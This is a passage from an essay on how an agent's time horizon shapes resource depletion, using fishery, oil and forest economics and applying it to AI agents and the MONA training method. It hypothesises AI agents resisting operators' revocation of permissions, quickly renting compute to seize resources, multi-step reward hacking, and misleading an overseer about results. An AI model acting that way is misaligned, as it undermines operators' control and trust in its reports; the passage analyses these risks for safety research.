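Grafton, Kompas and Hilborn made a similar point about real fisheries in *Science* in 2007. They studied bigeye and yellowfin tuna in the western and central Pacific, and northern tiger prawns and orange roughy in Australia. According to Mongabay's *Conservation promotes larger fish stocks and higher profits for fishermen* (2007), they found that profits were highest when stocks were larger than the usual target, the stock that gives the maximum sustainable yield. Plentiful fish are easier to catch, so crews spend less on fuel and other expenses. Users of more overexploited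 fisheries stood to gain more from rebuilding them. The researchers argued that extinction was not a real threat even at high discount rates.

These findings weaken Clark's conclusion about extinction more than they weaken the case that impatience speeds up depletion. Rebuilding a stock means catching less now in return for higher profits later, and an agent with a short enough horizon will refuse that trade. Hilborn told Mongabay that fishers would need long-term harvesting rights to benefit from the larger stock themselves. An agent whose horizon ends next month, like a fisher without such rights, would not benefit from the larger stock.

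### The dispute over extinction

Clark, Munro and Sumaila (2010), in *Limits to the Privatization of Fishery Resources*, replied that the old fear of extinction under private ownership was "not baseless". In a comment with the same title, Kompas, Hilborn and Grafton answered that nobody can presume that extinction is the owner's best strategy. They argued that the most profitable stock may be larger than the one that gives the maximum sustainable yield, even if the population grows very slowly and the discount rate is much higher than its growth rate.

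In the model with rising costs, an owner whose discount rate is twice the growth rate keeps more than half of the unfished population only if fishing stops paying at a stock above 40,000. If fishing stops paying at 15,000, the owner keeps about 23,000. The claim is correct for some fisheries, but the fish there survive because they are expensive to catch.

The disagreement then narrowed to how the catch depends on effort and stock. Suppose the catch is

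*h* = *qE*^*a* × *S*^*b*,

where *E* is fishing effort, such as days at sea, and *q*, *a* and *b* are constants. For an owner who takes a fixed share of the stock each year, say 10%, the cost per fish is proportional to *S*^((1−*a*−*b*)/*a*). If *a* + *b* is greater than 1, the exponent is negative, so the cost per fish rises without limit as the stock approaches zero. If *a* + *b* equals 1, the last fish cost no more than the first.

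Clark proved that extinction is never the most profitable plan when *a* + *b* is greater than 1, whatever the discount rate. When the sum is 1 or less, extinction is the most profitable plan under some combination of prices, costs and discount rates. Grafton and colleagues' estimates of *a* and *b* added up to exactly 1 for one of the fisheries in the 2007 article. Rising costs therefore can't rule out extinction as the most profitable plan for that fishery, though Clark's result doesn't mean that the owner should exhaust it.

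An earlier exchange depended on the same calculation. The economist Vernon Smith published a model in 1977 in which a slow-growing species goes extinct even under ideal management. Sinn (1982), in *The Economic Theory of Species Extinction*, traced this result to Smith's assumption that half as many fishers facing half as many fish catch half as much. That would be true if the ocean were also half the size, but it stays the same size, so the remaining fish are spread more thinly and each fisher should catch less. When Sinn changed this one assumption, extinction was never the best plan.

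Sinn noted that the argument fails for animals that gather in large groups, such as the Peruvian anchovy. A crew that finds a school can fill its nets however few schools remain, so the catch per fisher may stay high until the last schools are caught. For these species there may be no cost floor, or one too low to matter.

Costs can also make the outcome depend on the starting stock. Olson and Roy (1996), in *On Conservation of Renewable Resources with Stock-Dependent Return and Nonconcave Production*, prove that conservation can be the best plan even if the discount rate exceeds the growth rate at every stock size, provided that a larger stock raises returns enough. In their numerical example, an extra unit of stock never adds more than 0.37 units of growth in a year. An owner with a discount rate of δ = 0.1 lets a small stock recover before harvesting it and never exhausts it. An owner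 with δ = 0.45 exhausts small stocks and conserves large ones. At δ = 0.47, the owner exhausts small and large stocks and conserves only those in between. The best harvest from a large stock would then leave too few animals to be worth keeping, so the owner takes them all.

In the same paper, Olson and Roy show more generally that, for all the returns they consider, a fully myopic agent takes at least as much from a given stock as a patient agent would. Costs affect how much the myopic agent takes, but in their model they never reverse this ordering.

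### An owner that has had enough

The examples so far assume that each fish is worth as much as the one before. Cropper, Weinstein and Zeckhauser, in *The Optimal Extinction of a Renewable Natural Resource*, studied owners whose benefits are not proportional to the harvest. They found that when the interest rate exceeds the species' growth potential, driving the species extinct is the owner's best plan only if the initial stock is small. If the initial stock is large enough, the species can survive even an infinite interest rate.

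A fish stock can survive even if its owner is fully myopic, meaning the owner has an infinite interest rate. Suppose the owner of the fast breeder can sell 10,000 fish a year and gets no reward from catching more, so it stops at 10,000. If the stock starts at 100,000, it falls for a while and then levels off at about 72,000 fish after each harvest, where yearly growth is also 10,000. If the stock starts at 30,000, growth can't keep up, and the same owner takes the last fish in the seventh year. The stock survives only if it starts above about 38,000.

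This protection requires a point beyond which consuming more doesn't increase the agent's reward. Diminishing returns alone don't provide one. With the logarithmic reward in the cake-eating example, another unit always adds some reward, so a fully myopic agent still takes the whole stock.

A patient owner may also drive a small stock to extinction. Many species have a minimum viable population, a level below which deaths outnumber births and the population dies out even without harvesting. *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources* (Cropper, 1988) shows that if a stock starts close enough to this level, extinction is the most profitable plan at any discount rate, as long as the owner can still harvest some animals profitably once the stock falls below it.

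The reason is that recovery takes so long. Suppose the number of animals above the minimum grows by at most 5% a year. A population that starts 100 above the minimum needs at least 94 years to get 10,000 above it. For an owner with a discount rate of 3%, which is below the growth rate, income that starts in 94 years counts for about 6% of its value. The owner does better by taking the few remaining animals. This holds even if the cost of catching the last animal is infinite, because the population will die out without anyone catching it. Cropper notes that open-access harvesting may have reduced the stock to such a low level. An impatient owner could do the same, and a later owner, however patient, would then have little reason to rebuild the stock.

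### How fast an owner can harvest

An agent can take everything at once only if it has the means. A limit on how many fish an owner can catch works like a limit on how many it wants. If the owner of the fast-breeding fish can catch only 10,000 a year, it can't exhaust a full stock, because the population can replace up to 12,500 a year.

With a limit of 15,000 fish a year, a fully myopic owner still exhausts the stock, but not until the 21st year. By then the owner has taken about 307,000 fish, three times as many as with no limit, because the stock has had time to regrow. Lower extraction capacity therefore reduces the intensity of use here but increases its extent.

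A fleet with a fixed number of boats also catches fewer fish as the stock thins out, so its capacity is closer to a fixed share of the stock than to a fixed number. Danassis, Erden and Faltings (2021), in *Improved Cooperation by Exploiting a Common Signal*, analyze a fishery of this kind, with several agents who each have a maximum effort per step. Fully myopic agents all fish at maximum effort, and together they remove a constant share *m* of the stock. The remaining share, 1 − *m*, then multiplies by a factor that approaches *e*^*r* when fish are scarce. A nearly empty fishery can therefore recover under maximum effort only if

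(1 − *m*) × *e*^*r* > 1, which means *m* < 1 − *e*^(−*r*).

For a growth rate of *r* = 1, the agents can remove up to 63% of the stock at every step without exhausting it. For *r* = 0.25, the limit is 22%. A slow-growing stock is easier to exhaust because agents need less capacity to outpace its growth, and this reason does not depend on the interest rate.

Danassis and colleagues express the threshold as a stock size, the limit of sustainable harvesting. For *N* agents with a maximum effort of 1 each and *r* = 1, the limit is about 0.79*N*. A fishery whose natural size is above that will survive maximum effort indefinitely. They also define a limit of immediate depletion, 0.5*N*. One step of maximum effort empties a fishery at or below that size.

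Even if the stock survives, agents fishing at maximum effort may earn little. When the stock only just survives, it is so small that each unit of effort catches few fish. With *r* = 1, agents that remove 43% of the stock at each step eventually harvest about 33% of the unfished population per step, close to the maximum possible. If they remove 60%, the stock still survives, but they harvest only about 13%, and a small increase in fishing capacity would wipe out the stock.

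### Where impatience does the most damage

Impatience is most destructive when a stock regrows slowly, the last unit costs little more to take than the first, and the agent can take most of the stock quickly. Rapid regrowth helps protect a stock from agents that give the future some weight or can't harvest faster than it regrows. But a fully myopic agent with no extraction costs and unlimited capacity takes everything, whatever the growth rate.

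Wild animals scattered across an ocean are partly protected by being hard to find, but many resources that an AI agent could reach through a computer are not. The last dollar in a bank account is as easy to transfer as the first, the balance grows by a few percent a year at best, and an agent with full access can empty the account in one step. A monthly allowance of computing time is different if it refills by the same amount no matter how much the agent used, as the apples in Gathering do.

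Operators can limit how fast an agent withdraws money from a bank account, just as nature limits how fast it can take resources from the ocean. If an agent with a one-day horizon has access to $100,000 and can transfer only $500 a day, it leaves at least $99,500. This works only if the agent can't raise its own limit within the day. In many other cases, an agent starts with little capacity and has to pay for more before it can take anything, and an impatient agent may not think the expense worthwhile.

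## The view that the answer depends on start-up costs

The owner of an oil field has to pay for wells, pumps and pipelines before selling the first barrel. An impatient owner wants the oil sooner but is also less willing to buy equipment that takes years to pay for itself. A short horizon can therefore speed up extraction or slow it down, depending on the start-up costs.

### Why a higher discount rate can slow extraction

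*The Effect of the Discount Rate on Depletion of Exhaustible Resources* (Farzin, 1984) showed that a higher discount rate can slow depletion, although economists had widely accepted that it speeds depletion up. A higher rate makes later sales count for less, which lowers the value of leaving a resource in the ground and speeds up extraction. It also raises the cost of the capital needed for extraction, because money spent on equipment has to earn a higher return, and this slows extraction down. Either effect can be larger.

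Suppose an oil field holds 1,000 barrels, each worth 1 unit of reward whenever the owner sells it. A pump costs 5 units and lifts one barrel a year, starting the year after the owner buys it. Pumps never wear out and have no resale value. To empty the field in *T* years, the owner buys 1,000/*T* pumps, and the project is worth

(1,000/*T*) × [(1 − γ^*T*)/δ − 5].

The fraction inside the brackets is the discounted value of the oil that one pump lifts in *T* years, and the 5 is the price of the pump. With more pumps the owner gets the oil sooner but spends more at the start. The table shows the most valuable plan at each discount rate.

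| Discount rate δ | Horizon in years | Pumps the owner buys | Years to empty the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 101 | 28 | 36 |
| 0.05 | 21 | 50 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 11 | 56 | 18 |
| 0.15 | 7.7 | 53 | 19 |
| 0.19 | 6.3 | 37 | 27 |
| 0.2 or more | 6 or less | 0 | never |

At discount rates between 1% and 10%, a more impatient owner empties the field faster. Above 10%, the cost of the pumps matters more, and extraction slows. At 20%, the owner reaches the investment threshold described earlier, where no pump can earn back its price, so the oil stays in the ground. Start-up costs can therefore change how much oil is extracted as well as how fast. Every owner who buys pumps eventually extracts all 1,000 barrels, but a slightly higher discount rate can lead an owner to buy no pumps and extract nothing.

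In this example, a larger field would take just as long to empty, because the owner would buy proportionally more pumps. In Farzin's model, the size of the stock matters, and there are always at least two ranges of sizes in which a higher discount rate slows depletion. The model also includes a substitute for the resource, such as solar power for oil. If the substitute takes a lot of capital to produce, a higher discount rate makes it more expensive, and buyers will pay more for the original resource before they switch. The owner then has a reason to save some of the resource for later.

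### Copper and coal

Farzin's result leaves open which effect is larger in real industries. Stollery (1990), in *The discount rate and resource extraction*, simulated copper and bituminous coal mining to find out. At the discount rates Stollery estimated for these industries, the two effects roughly canceled out, so a somewhat higher or lower rate would have left the pace of extraction about the same.

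In the oil field example, there is also a range of discount rates over which extraction doesn't change: the owner takes 18 years to empty the field at any rate from 7% to 13%. Someone who compared only owners in that range would conclude that impatience has no effect on extraction, although owners with much higher rates would extract nothing.

Stollery's result also weakens the common criticism that mining companies extract too quickly because their discount rates are higher than society's. For copper and coal, the higher rates also discouraged the companies from building mines.

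### The risk of losing an asset

Farzin's argument is hard to test on real owners because their discount rates are hard to observe. Bohn and Deacon (1997), in *Ownership Risk, Investment, and the Use of Natural Resources*, instead used the risk that an owner will lose the asset, which should have the same effect as a high discount rate. They counted anything that takes away an investor's claim to future earnings, including government seizure, unexpected taxes, theft and capricious court rulings.

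Let *r* be the interest rate and π (pi) the chance that the owner loses the asset before next year. Next year's profit is worth something to the owner only if the loss doesn't happen, so the effective discount factor is

γ = (1 − π)/(1 + *r*).

With a 5% interest rate and no risk, the discount factor is 0.952. A yearly risk of 10% lowers it to 0.857, which is equivalent to raising the discount rate from 5% to about 17%. This shortens the owner's horizon from 21 years to 7. The same reasoning applies to the robot that may break down at any step.

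In the oil field example, a 10% risk would slow extraction only slightly, so the field would last 21 years instead of 20. At a risk of 12.5% or more, the owner would buy no pumps.

In Bohn and Deacon's model of oil production, new equipment starts working only in the period after the owner buys it. When the risk of seizure rises, an owner who already has equipment uses it to pump faster and sell as much as possible before a seizure. But the owner also buys less new equipment, which makes oil more expensive to produce in later years and slows production. Whether the owner extracts faster or slower in the long run depends on how much equipment the oil requires.

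In Bohn and Deacon's model, people can clear a forest with ordinary labor and few specialized machines, so a shortage of equipment does little to slow them. A standing forest is savings that the owner may lose, so a higher risk of losing it gives the owner more reason to cut it now. Bohn and Deacon therefore expected insecure ownership to reduce forests, but they treated the direction of its effect on oil as an empirical question.

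### Measuring security of ownership

Bohn and Deacon could not observe π directly, so they estimated it from how much countries invest. They reasoned that people invest less where they fear losing what they build. If a political condition is associated with low investment in otherwise similar countries, it probably indicates insecure ownership.

The study started with 3,225 observations, each giving one country's investment in one year as a share of its national output. It used regression, a statistical method for separating the influence of several factors. The economic factors included output per worker, secondary schooling and openness to trade. The political factors were the type of government and the frequency of revolutions, political assassinations, purges, guerrilla warfare and major constitutional changes.

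The regression gave each political factor a weight. After adjusting for the other factors, parliamentary democracies invested 8.5 percentage points more of their national output than monarchies, a large gap when the average country invested about 16%. Each additional percentage point in the yearly chance of a revolution was associated with 0.14 percentage points less investment. Bohn and Deacon multiplied each country's political characteristics by these weights and added the results to get their index of ownership security. A higher number means that owners are less likely to lose their assets.

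An index built this way can also include the effects of anything else that varies with politics and discourages investment. Purges, for example, were associated with higher investment, which is hard to explain as an effect of insecurity. Bohn and Deacon suspected that this association reflected some other difference between Latin American and African countries, because the Latin American countries in one of their government categories had both more purges and more investment.

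### Less drilling, slower pumping and fewer trees

Bohn and Deacon then tested whether the index predicted how countries use oil and forests. For oil exploration, they had to separate the effect of politics from that of geology, since companies drill more where there is more oil to find. They estimated how much oil each country had from the share of its wells that struck oil, and also accounted for the oil price, the depth of the deposits and the country's land area. An increase of one standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) in ownership security went with 46% more wells drilled per year.

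The same increase in security also went with a 25% increase in oil output relative to known reserves. This ratio is close to what intensity means here, so people with less secure claims to oil were using it less intensively.

Forests showed the opposite pattern. Countries with less secure ownership lost more forest. Across 71 countries, a difference of one standard deviation in the index went with a difference of 2.32 percentage points in the change in forest area between 1980 and 1985, about half the average change.

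These figures come from the 1997 version. In the journal article of the same name, Deacon and Bohn (2000) again report that ownership security has a significant and sizable effect on the use of both forests and petroleum. They also confirm that ownership risk slows resource use in some circumstances, contrary to the conventional view.

### What happens within a single country

The main weakness of this evidence is that it mostly compares one country with another. Countries with secure ownership differ from the rest in many other ways, some of which could also affect how they use resources. Economists often deal with this by adding country fixed effects, which compare each country only with itself at other times. When Bohn and Deacon did this, the index no longer had a statistically significant effect on either drilling or oil output. The effect may still exist, because the index changes too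 little within most countries for this test to be conclusive.

Some estimates also depend on other choices. Bohn and Deacon allowed for the OPEC cartel's limits on oil output only between 1974 and 1985. When they treated OPEC members separately in every year, the estimated effect of security on output fell by almost half, though it remained statistically significant. For forests, a method that gives less weight to extreme cases halved the estimate and made it insignificant.

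Bohn and Deacon also analyzed oil output separately in 25 countries, and the index had a significant effect in only seven. Output rose when ownership became more secure in West Germany, Mexico, Peru and Turkey, but rose when it became riskier in Iran, Iraq and Oman. Ownership in these last three countries was unusually insecure, and the risk changed often.

In Bohn and Deacon's explanation, producers with working wells pump faster when they expect to lose them. Over a longer period, though, countries where ownership is insecure attract less investment in wells and pipelines, so they extract more slowly.

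This explanation fits another of Bohn and Deacon's results. When they estimated the effect of each political factor on oil output separately, they found that countries with safer types of government pumped faster, as the index predicts. But so did countries with more assassinations and guerrilla warfare, which are signs of insecurity. They suggest that the type of government mainly indicates how likely producers are to lose their equipment, while violent events indicate how likely producers are to lose the oil itself. They accept that there may be other explanations.

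### Later evidence on oil

Several later studies of oil avoid some of the problems with comparing whole countries. Cust and Harding (2020) studied exploration near national borders, assuming that governments drew the borders without regard to where the oil was. In data from 88 countries between 1966 and 2010, companies drilled more than twice as much on the side with better institutions. This makes it less likely that geology explains Bohn and Deacon's drilling result, although better institutions can encourage drilling in ways other than protecting ownership.

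*I'll Pay You Later* (Paltseva, Toews and Troya-Martinez, 2023) uses a sudden change in the risk that governments would seize foreign companies' oil fields. Until the late 1960s, the United States, Britain and France often used or threatened military force to protect their companies' contracts abroad. Between 1966 and 1967, the average number of interventions fell from 2.4 a year to 1, and governments in many developing countries became freer to seize the fields. The paper compares fields in countries with weak institutions, where seizure was now a serious risk, with fields in countries where strong institutions still protected the companies.

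They measured how long each field took to reach two-thirds of the investment, production and tax payments of its first 35 years. Before 1967 the timing was similar in both groups. Afterward, fields in countries with weak institutions fell about five years behind. A newer version of the study, *The Geoeconomics of Contract Enforcement* (Paltseva, Toews and Troya-Martinez, 2026), puts the delay in production at two to four years. Because the delay appeared only after the risk rose, poor infrastructure or corruption alone can't easily explain it.

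The companies may also have had a strategic reason to wait. In the researchers' model, a government compares what it could gain by seizing a field today with the taxes it expects if it leaves the company alone. By starting small and investing more over time, the company keeps the expected taxes worth more than what the government could seize. The data fit this account, since the delay shrank the longer companies and governments worked together and disappeared after about 25 years. But the strategy works only if the government has a long enough horizon to care about future taxes.

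Merrill and Orlando (2020), in *Oil at risk*, found evidence of the rush among nine national oil monopolies in the Middle East and North Africa, which already had equipment in place and could not easily move abroad. They used monthly data to compare each country with itself over time, and found that oil output was 0.24–0.27% higher 6 to 15 months after each additional violent attack. Attacks on the government and the police, the institutions that protect property, had larger effects.

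About four-fifths of the attacks in Merrill and Orlando's data took place in Iraq, whose oil output also varied more than any other country's. If Iraq's output grew for other reasons while violence was rising, that could account for part of the result. But they found the same pattern after adjusting for the war in Iraq.

The two studies are consistent if the important difference is whether the equipment already exists. The international companies held back from developing new fields, while the national monopolies ran their existing fields harder.

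A single industry can also alternate between the two situations. Jaakkola, Spiro and van Benthem (2019), in *Finders, Keepers?*, describe a cycle in which a government sets low taxes to attract investment in a resource, then raises them once companies have paid for the equipment. The companies stop investing, which eventually leads the government to lower taxes again. They document such cycles in many countries. The risk here depends partly on how much the companies have already built, whereas Bohn and Deacon treat it as something owners can't influence.

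### Why forests are less clear-cut

Later research has complicated the forest half of Bohn and Deacon's comparison. *The Economics of Tropical Deforestation*, a review by Balboni, Berman and colleagues (2023), notes that standard theory predicts too much cutting where property rights are unclear, but calls the evidence on this point "surprisingly ambiguous".

One possible reason is that many people who clear tropical forests want the land more than the wood. Balboni and colleagues point to cattle ranching in Brazil and oil palm in Indonesia. An oil palm plantation is an investment, because the owner has to plant the trees and wait for them to bear fruit. Someone who expects to lose the land within a few years has less reason to clear it for a plantation, so insecure ownership could protect some forests for the same reason it protects oil fields.

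Logging can also be a kind of investment. *A Note on High Discount Rates and Depletion of Primary Forests* (Bulte and van Soest, 1996) models a company with the right to log an area for 50 years. Old forest has stopped growing, but if the company cuts only the largest trees, the smaller ones get more light and grow into a second harvest. A more impatient company cares less about the second harvest, so it has less reason to open up the old forest early. In the paper's simulations, which included no equipment costs, raising the discount rate from a low level made the old forest last longer, but raising it further made the forest run out sooner.

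The number of users matters too. *Non-cooperative resource exploitation by patient players*, discussed earlier, showed that rivals speed up depletion. *Ownership Risk and the Use of Common-Pool Natural Resources* models several firms that share a stock, some of which may lose access, but nobody knows which. A higher risk of losing access can lead every firm to extract less now, depending on how strongly buyers respond to the price. A firm that keeps its access would share the remaining stock with fewer rivals, so it has more to gain from leaving some for later.

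The labels "forest" and "oil" are therefore only shorthand for low and high start-up costs. The argument that impatience speeds up depletion fits a forest that someone can cut and sell with the tools at hand, but a forest that someone has to turn into a plantation before it pays is closer to an undeveloped oil field.

### Capacity that an AI agent already has

The same distinction applies to AI agents. An agent that already controls running servers, a funded account or a working factory can use them at once, so the forest case is the closer analogy. The oil case is closer if the agent would first have to build a data center or open a mine.

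Suppose an agent with a discount rate of 30% takes over the oil field after someone else has installed 50 pumps. It would never have bought a pump itself, but since the pumps are already there, it runs all of them and empties the field in 20 years, as fast as the owner with a 5% rate who would have paid for them. If the previous owner had left 1,000 pumps, the agent would empty the field in one year.

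If the agent could sell the pumps for 4 units each, it would instead sell them all and leave the oil in the ground, because twenty years of oil from one pump are worth only about 3.3 units to it. Existing capacity leads to fast extraction only when using it is worth more to the agent than selling it. This exception doesn't apply to money in an account, because it needs no equipment.

Renting is probably more important for AI agents, because they can rent computing power by the hour. Renting turns a start-up cost into a running cost. Suppose pumps can be rented immediately for half a unit a year. Each pump earns 1 unit and costs half a unit in the same year, so renting is profitable at any discount rate. The agent with a 30% rate, which would never buy a pump, now rents 1,000 and empties the field in a year. An agent with a 1% rate would still do better to buy 28 pumps and take 36 years, because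 that plan is worth about 697 units to it and renting is worth 500. When pumps can be rented, the impatient agent therefore extracts the oil faster than the patient one.

An impatient agent is restrained by how much it must itself spend before it gets anything back, and by how long it then has to wait. That amount can be small even when a resource usually takes a lot of capital to extract. A data center costs a great deal to build, but an agent that can rent part of one faces almost none of that cost.

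Operators can also shorten an agent's horizon by making its continued access uncertain. If an agent expects a 10% chance each day of losing its permissions, its horizon is about ten days, even if its goal gives equal weight to every day. Judging by the oil evidence, such an agent would put less into long projects and might make heavier use of the resources it could already reach. An operator who wanted only the first effect would also have to limit how much the agent can take per day.

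An agent's use of resources also depends on what it expects to lose. If it may lose the money in its account but will keep its servers, it has a reason to spend the money quickly but no new reason to neglect the servers. If it may lose the servers, it has a reason to skip maintenance and upgrades that would bring benefits later, much as oil companies put off buying equipment that a government might seize.

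Unlike the owners in Bohn and Deacon's model, an agent may be able to change its risk of losing resources. The oil companies that Paltseva and colleagues studied kept their early investments small so that governments had less reason to seize them. An agent might similarly use less than it could if it expected heavy use to lead its operators to revoke its permissions. It might also try to prevent them from doing so. Like resisting shutdown, both responses require giving something up now, so an agent with a short enough horizon would do neither and would use what it has.

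## The view that intermediate horizons do the most damage

Damage may peak at intermediate horizons rather than rise or fall steadily as the horizon shortens. An owner who cares about the next twenty years may leave a fish stock intact, while one who cares about the next three may fish it out. An owner who cares only about this afternoon may never buy the boat needed to fish at all.

A reader replied to the proposal for a one-day agent by imagining an aligned agent, meaning one that wants what people want, with a shorter and shorter horizon. The reader argued that the agent serves people best with an unlimited horizon, or with whatever discounting people would endorse on reflection. As the horizon shrinks, the agent becomes more willing to destroy resources for near-term prosperity. It becomes too shortsighted to do much harm only when the horizon is very short.

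Suppose an aligned agent runs a town's finances. Whatever its horizon, it wants the residents to prosper just as much, but only until its horizon ends. With a fifty-year horizon, it maintains the reservoir and the roads. With a five-year horizon, it stops the maintenance, sells the woodland for timber and spends the pension fund, and the residents live very well for five years. With a one-minute horizon, it doesn't have time to complete a sale.

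The reader didn't say where the turning point is, because it depends on what the agent can do. A very capable agent might do a lot of damage within hours, so the reader thought even a horizon of seconds would be risky.

### A fishery without boats

The effects described in the last two sections are enough to produce such a peak. Suppose the owner of the fast-breeding fish from earlier, with a growth rate of 0.5 and an unfished population of 100,000, starts without boats. A fleet costs 40,000 units, arrives a year after the owner orders it and can catch any number of fish at no further cost.

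| Discount rate δ | Horizon in years | Buys the fleet? | Fish left after the first harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11 | yes | 40,000 |
| 0.3 | 4.3 | yes | 20,000 |
| 0.5 | 3 | yes | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | yes | 0 |
| 2 | 1.5 | no | 100,000 |

An owner with a discount rate δ of 0.5 or more would catch all the fish as soon as the boats arrived, so the fleet is worth 100,000/(1+δ) to that owner at the time of purchase. This exceeds the price only if δ is below 1.5. Owners with horizons between about 1.7 and 3 years therefore catch the most fish. More patient owners leave some fish for later harvests, and less patient owners catch none because they won't buy boats.

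The turning point depends on the price of the fleet. If the fleet costs 10,000 units, it is worth buying at any discount rate below 9, so only a horizon of less than about 1.1 years protects the fish. If the owner already has the boats, shortening the horizon never saves the fish, and even a fully myopic owner takes them all. A capable agent is much like an owner with cheap boats, because it needs less upfront investment to start.

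### Building capacity within a window

A capable agent can also use part of its time to become more capable. Suppose an agent has a fixed window of *T* steps. At each step it either doubles its extraction capacity, which starts at 1 unit, or extracts as much as its current capacity allows. It should do all its doubling first, so that every extraction benefits. If it doubles *k* times and extracts for the remaining steps, it takes

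2^*k* × (*T* − *k*).

The agent can take at most 2^(*T*−1). With two or more steps, it takes this amount whether it extracts only in the last step or in the last two.

| Steps in the window | Most it can take from an unlimited stock | Average per step | Average share of a stock of 16 taken per step | The same, if capacity starts at 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 6% | 50% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 6% | 50% |
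| 3 | 4 | 1.3 | 8% | 33% |
| 5 | 16 | 3.2 | 20% | 20% |
| 10 | 512 | 51.2 | 10% | 10% |

When the stock is unlimited, the average amount an agent takes per step rises with the length of its window, for windows of two steps or more. This counts against the claim that a shorter horizon always means more intensive use. The impatient agents in the cake-eating example consumed faster because they could reach the whole cake from the start, but an agent that has to build up its capacity first has no time to do so in a short window.

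An agent with fewer than five steps can't exhaust a stock of 16 units. With five steps it just can, and its average intensity, measured against the original stock, peaks at 20% per step. An agent with ten steps also takes all 16 units, but over twice as long. Intensity in this model is therefore highest at an intermediate horizon, even though nothing regrows and the agent doesn't discount.

If capacity starts at 8, two steps are enough to exhaust the stock, and the peak moves to the shortest windows. Beyond that point, a shorter window means more intensive use, as in the cake example. Shortening the horizon can therefore slow a weak agent's use of the resource and speed up a strong agent's.

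For windows of at least two steps, an agent with a starting capacity of *c* can exhaust a stock of size *S* once the window reaches

1 + log₂(*S*/*c*) steps,

rounded up to a whole number. A stock of a million units lasts through any window shorter than 21 steps if capacity starts at 1, and shorter than 11 steps if it starts at 1,000. A stock a thousand times larger protects itself for only about ten more steps. If operators choose a window that is safe for today's agent, a few doublings of its starting capacity can make the same window unsafe.

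How long a step lasts depends on what the agent is building. A fishing company might need several years to double its fleet, so ten steps would take decades. An agent that rents computing power might double its capacity in an hour if it has the money, so ten steps would take ten hours. In the model, doubling also never gets harder, which is unrealistic for long windows because budgets, supply shortages and operators' limits would eventually slow the agent down.

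### What fits into 88 hours

Running many agents at once is another way to fit more work into a short window. In September 2026, OpenAI used AI agents to solve a famous mathematical problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the successful group involved on the order of 10,000 agents working at once and reached the solution about 88 hours after the first agents started. If 10,000 agents had worked throughout, their combined working time would have been about 100 years. The work on this problem took 2.7 million messages between agents and about 130 billion tokens (word fragments).

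OpenAI's staff directed the run. They gave different groups of agents different versions of the problem. After nearly 100 agents solved a related problem in about 50 hours, the staff moved agents over from other tasks, and later passed useful ideas from one group to another. They also monitored the agents and kept them isolated. The run illustrates how much work agents can do in a few days, and OpenAI's account doesn't indicate that the agents misbehaved or took resources they weren't supposed to have.

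The run did use a lot of resources for such a short period. The agents produced about 300 billion tokens across all the problems they attempted. The blogger Willison priced these at $15 million, using the public price of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model, but OpenAI used a more capable internal model whose cost isn't public.

In the doubling model, 10,000 agents that each start with a capacity of 1 are equivalent to one agent that starts with 10,000. They need about 13 fewer steps to exhaust a large stock than a single agent that starts with 1. Even if each agent were limited to one day, 10,000 of them could do about 27 years of work. But extra agents help much less when the delay is physical, because they can't make fish breed sooner or pump oil from a well that nobody has drilled. A short window therefore protects resources that take time to reach more than it protects those an agent can reach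 through a computer.

### A patient agent that isn't aligned

The reader's argument that a long horizon is safe depends on the agent wanting what people want. Suppose instead that the owner of the fishery wants only to catch fish. With a discount rate of 0.1, it still leaves 40,000 in the water, but for its own later use. It takes all 12,000 fish the population adds each year, so nobody else can fish there without reducing its harvest. It also has more to gain than an impatient owner from keeping others out, which is consistent with the Gathering experiment, where more patient agents attacked more readily.

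Over a century, the patient owner takes more than twelve times as many fish as the intermediate owner, who has a discount rate of 0.5 and destroys the stock in the first harvest. The intermediate owner does more damage if damage is measured by how few fish remain, but the patient owner does more if it is measured by how many are taken. The patient owner might also use its earnings to buy boats for other fisheries. By the second measure, then, damage need not fall again as horizons lengthen.

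The recovery at long horizons also depends on whether the stock can regrow. A patient agent that wants only oil may pump more slowly than an impatient one, but it has no reason to leave any in the ground for others. An aligned agent might leave some, because it would take into account what other people could do with it.

Even for an aligned agent, the longest possible horizon may not be the best. If people would want to discount the future somewhat, a more patient agent would save resources for the distant future when people would rather use them now. The town's residents might reasonably object to an agent that refused to repair the hospital so that it could fund one in 500 years. The reader's argument allows for an agent being too patient, since it compares the agent with whatever discounting people would endorse.

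### Using an overseer's foresight

Some researchers have considered fully myopic agents because a short horizon might make an agent more destructive. But it is hard to get useful work out of such agents. For example, an agent that tried to make people as happy as possible for the next three seconds would not be much help.

The reader described a way around this, in which an overseer judges how valuable each action is likely to be for the future and rewards the agent immediately, without waiting for the outcome. The agent can then take actions with long-term benefits without planning for them itself.

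In the fishery, a fully myopic agent with boats would normally take every fish. Suppose an overseer with a discount rate of 0.1 also gives it points for the fish it leaves, equal to their value to the overseer. If 35,000 fish remain, leaving one more in the water earns about 1.05 points and catching it earns 1, so the agent leaves it. If 45,000 remain, leaving one more earns about 0.95 points, so the agent catches it. It stops fishing when 40,000 remain, as a patient owner would, although it gives no weight to next year's harvest.

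The restraint comes entirely from the overseer. An overseer who believed that the population could grow by at most 10% a year, when it can grow by 50%, would reward the agent for taking every fish. An overseer with a discount rate of 0.5 would do the same even with accurate information. An overseer who wanted to build a fishing empire would reward the agent for buying more boats. This kind of myopia doesn't limit extent by itself, because the agent can acquire as much as the overseer approves of.

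The reader also warned that a system may be less myopic than its training suggests. A language model trained to predict one token at a time probably learns to think ahead to the rest of the sentence, because that helps it predict the next token. An agent that learns to imitate an overseer's judgments might likewise learn to plan.

### How MONA works

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a training method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA). They designed it to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent needs at least two steps to earn a high reward by doing something its designers wouldn't want.

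In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action can look good because it sets up a trick that pays off several steps later. MONA instead trains the agent to maximize only

reward now + approval now.

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. It can come from a person, a written rule or another AI model, but it must not depend on observing the action's results. If it did, a successful trick would earn approval, and the agent would again have a reason to attempt one.

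Farquhar and colleagues show that an ordinary agent has an incentive to influence every later state and reward, while a MONA agent has an incentive to influence only its current state, reward and approval. A MONA agent might still mislead the overseer about the present step. The agent in the fishery, for example, could earn more points by exaggerating how many fish it had left.

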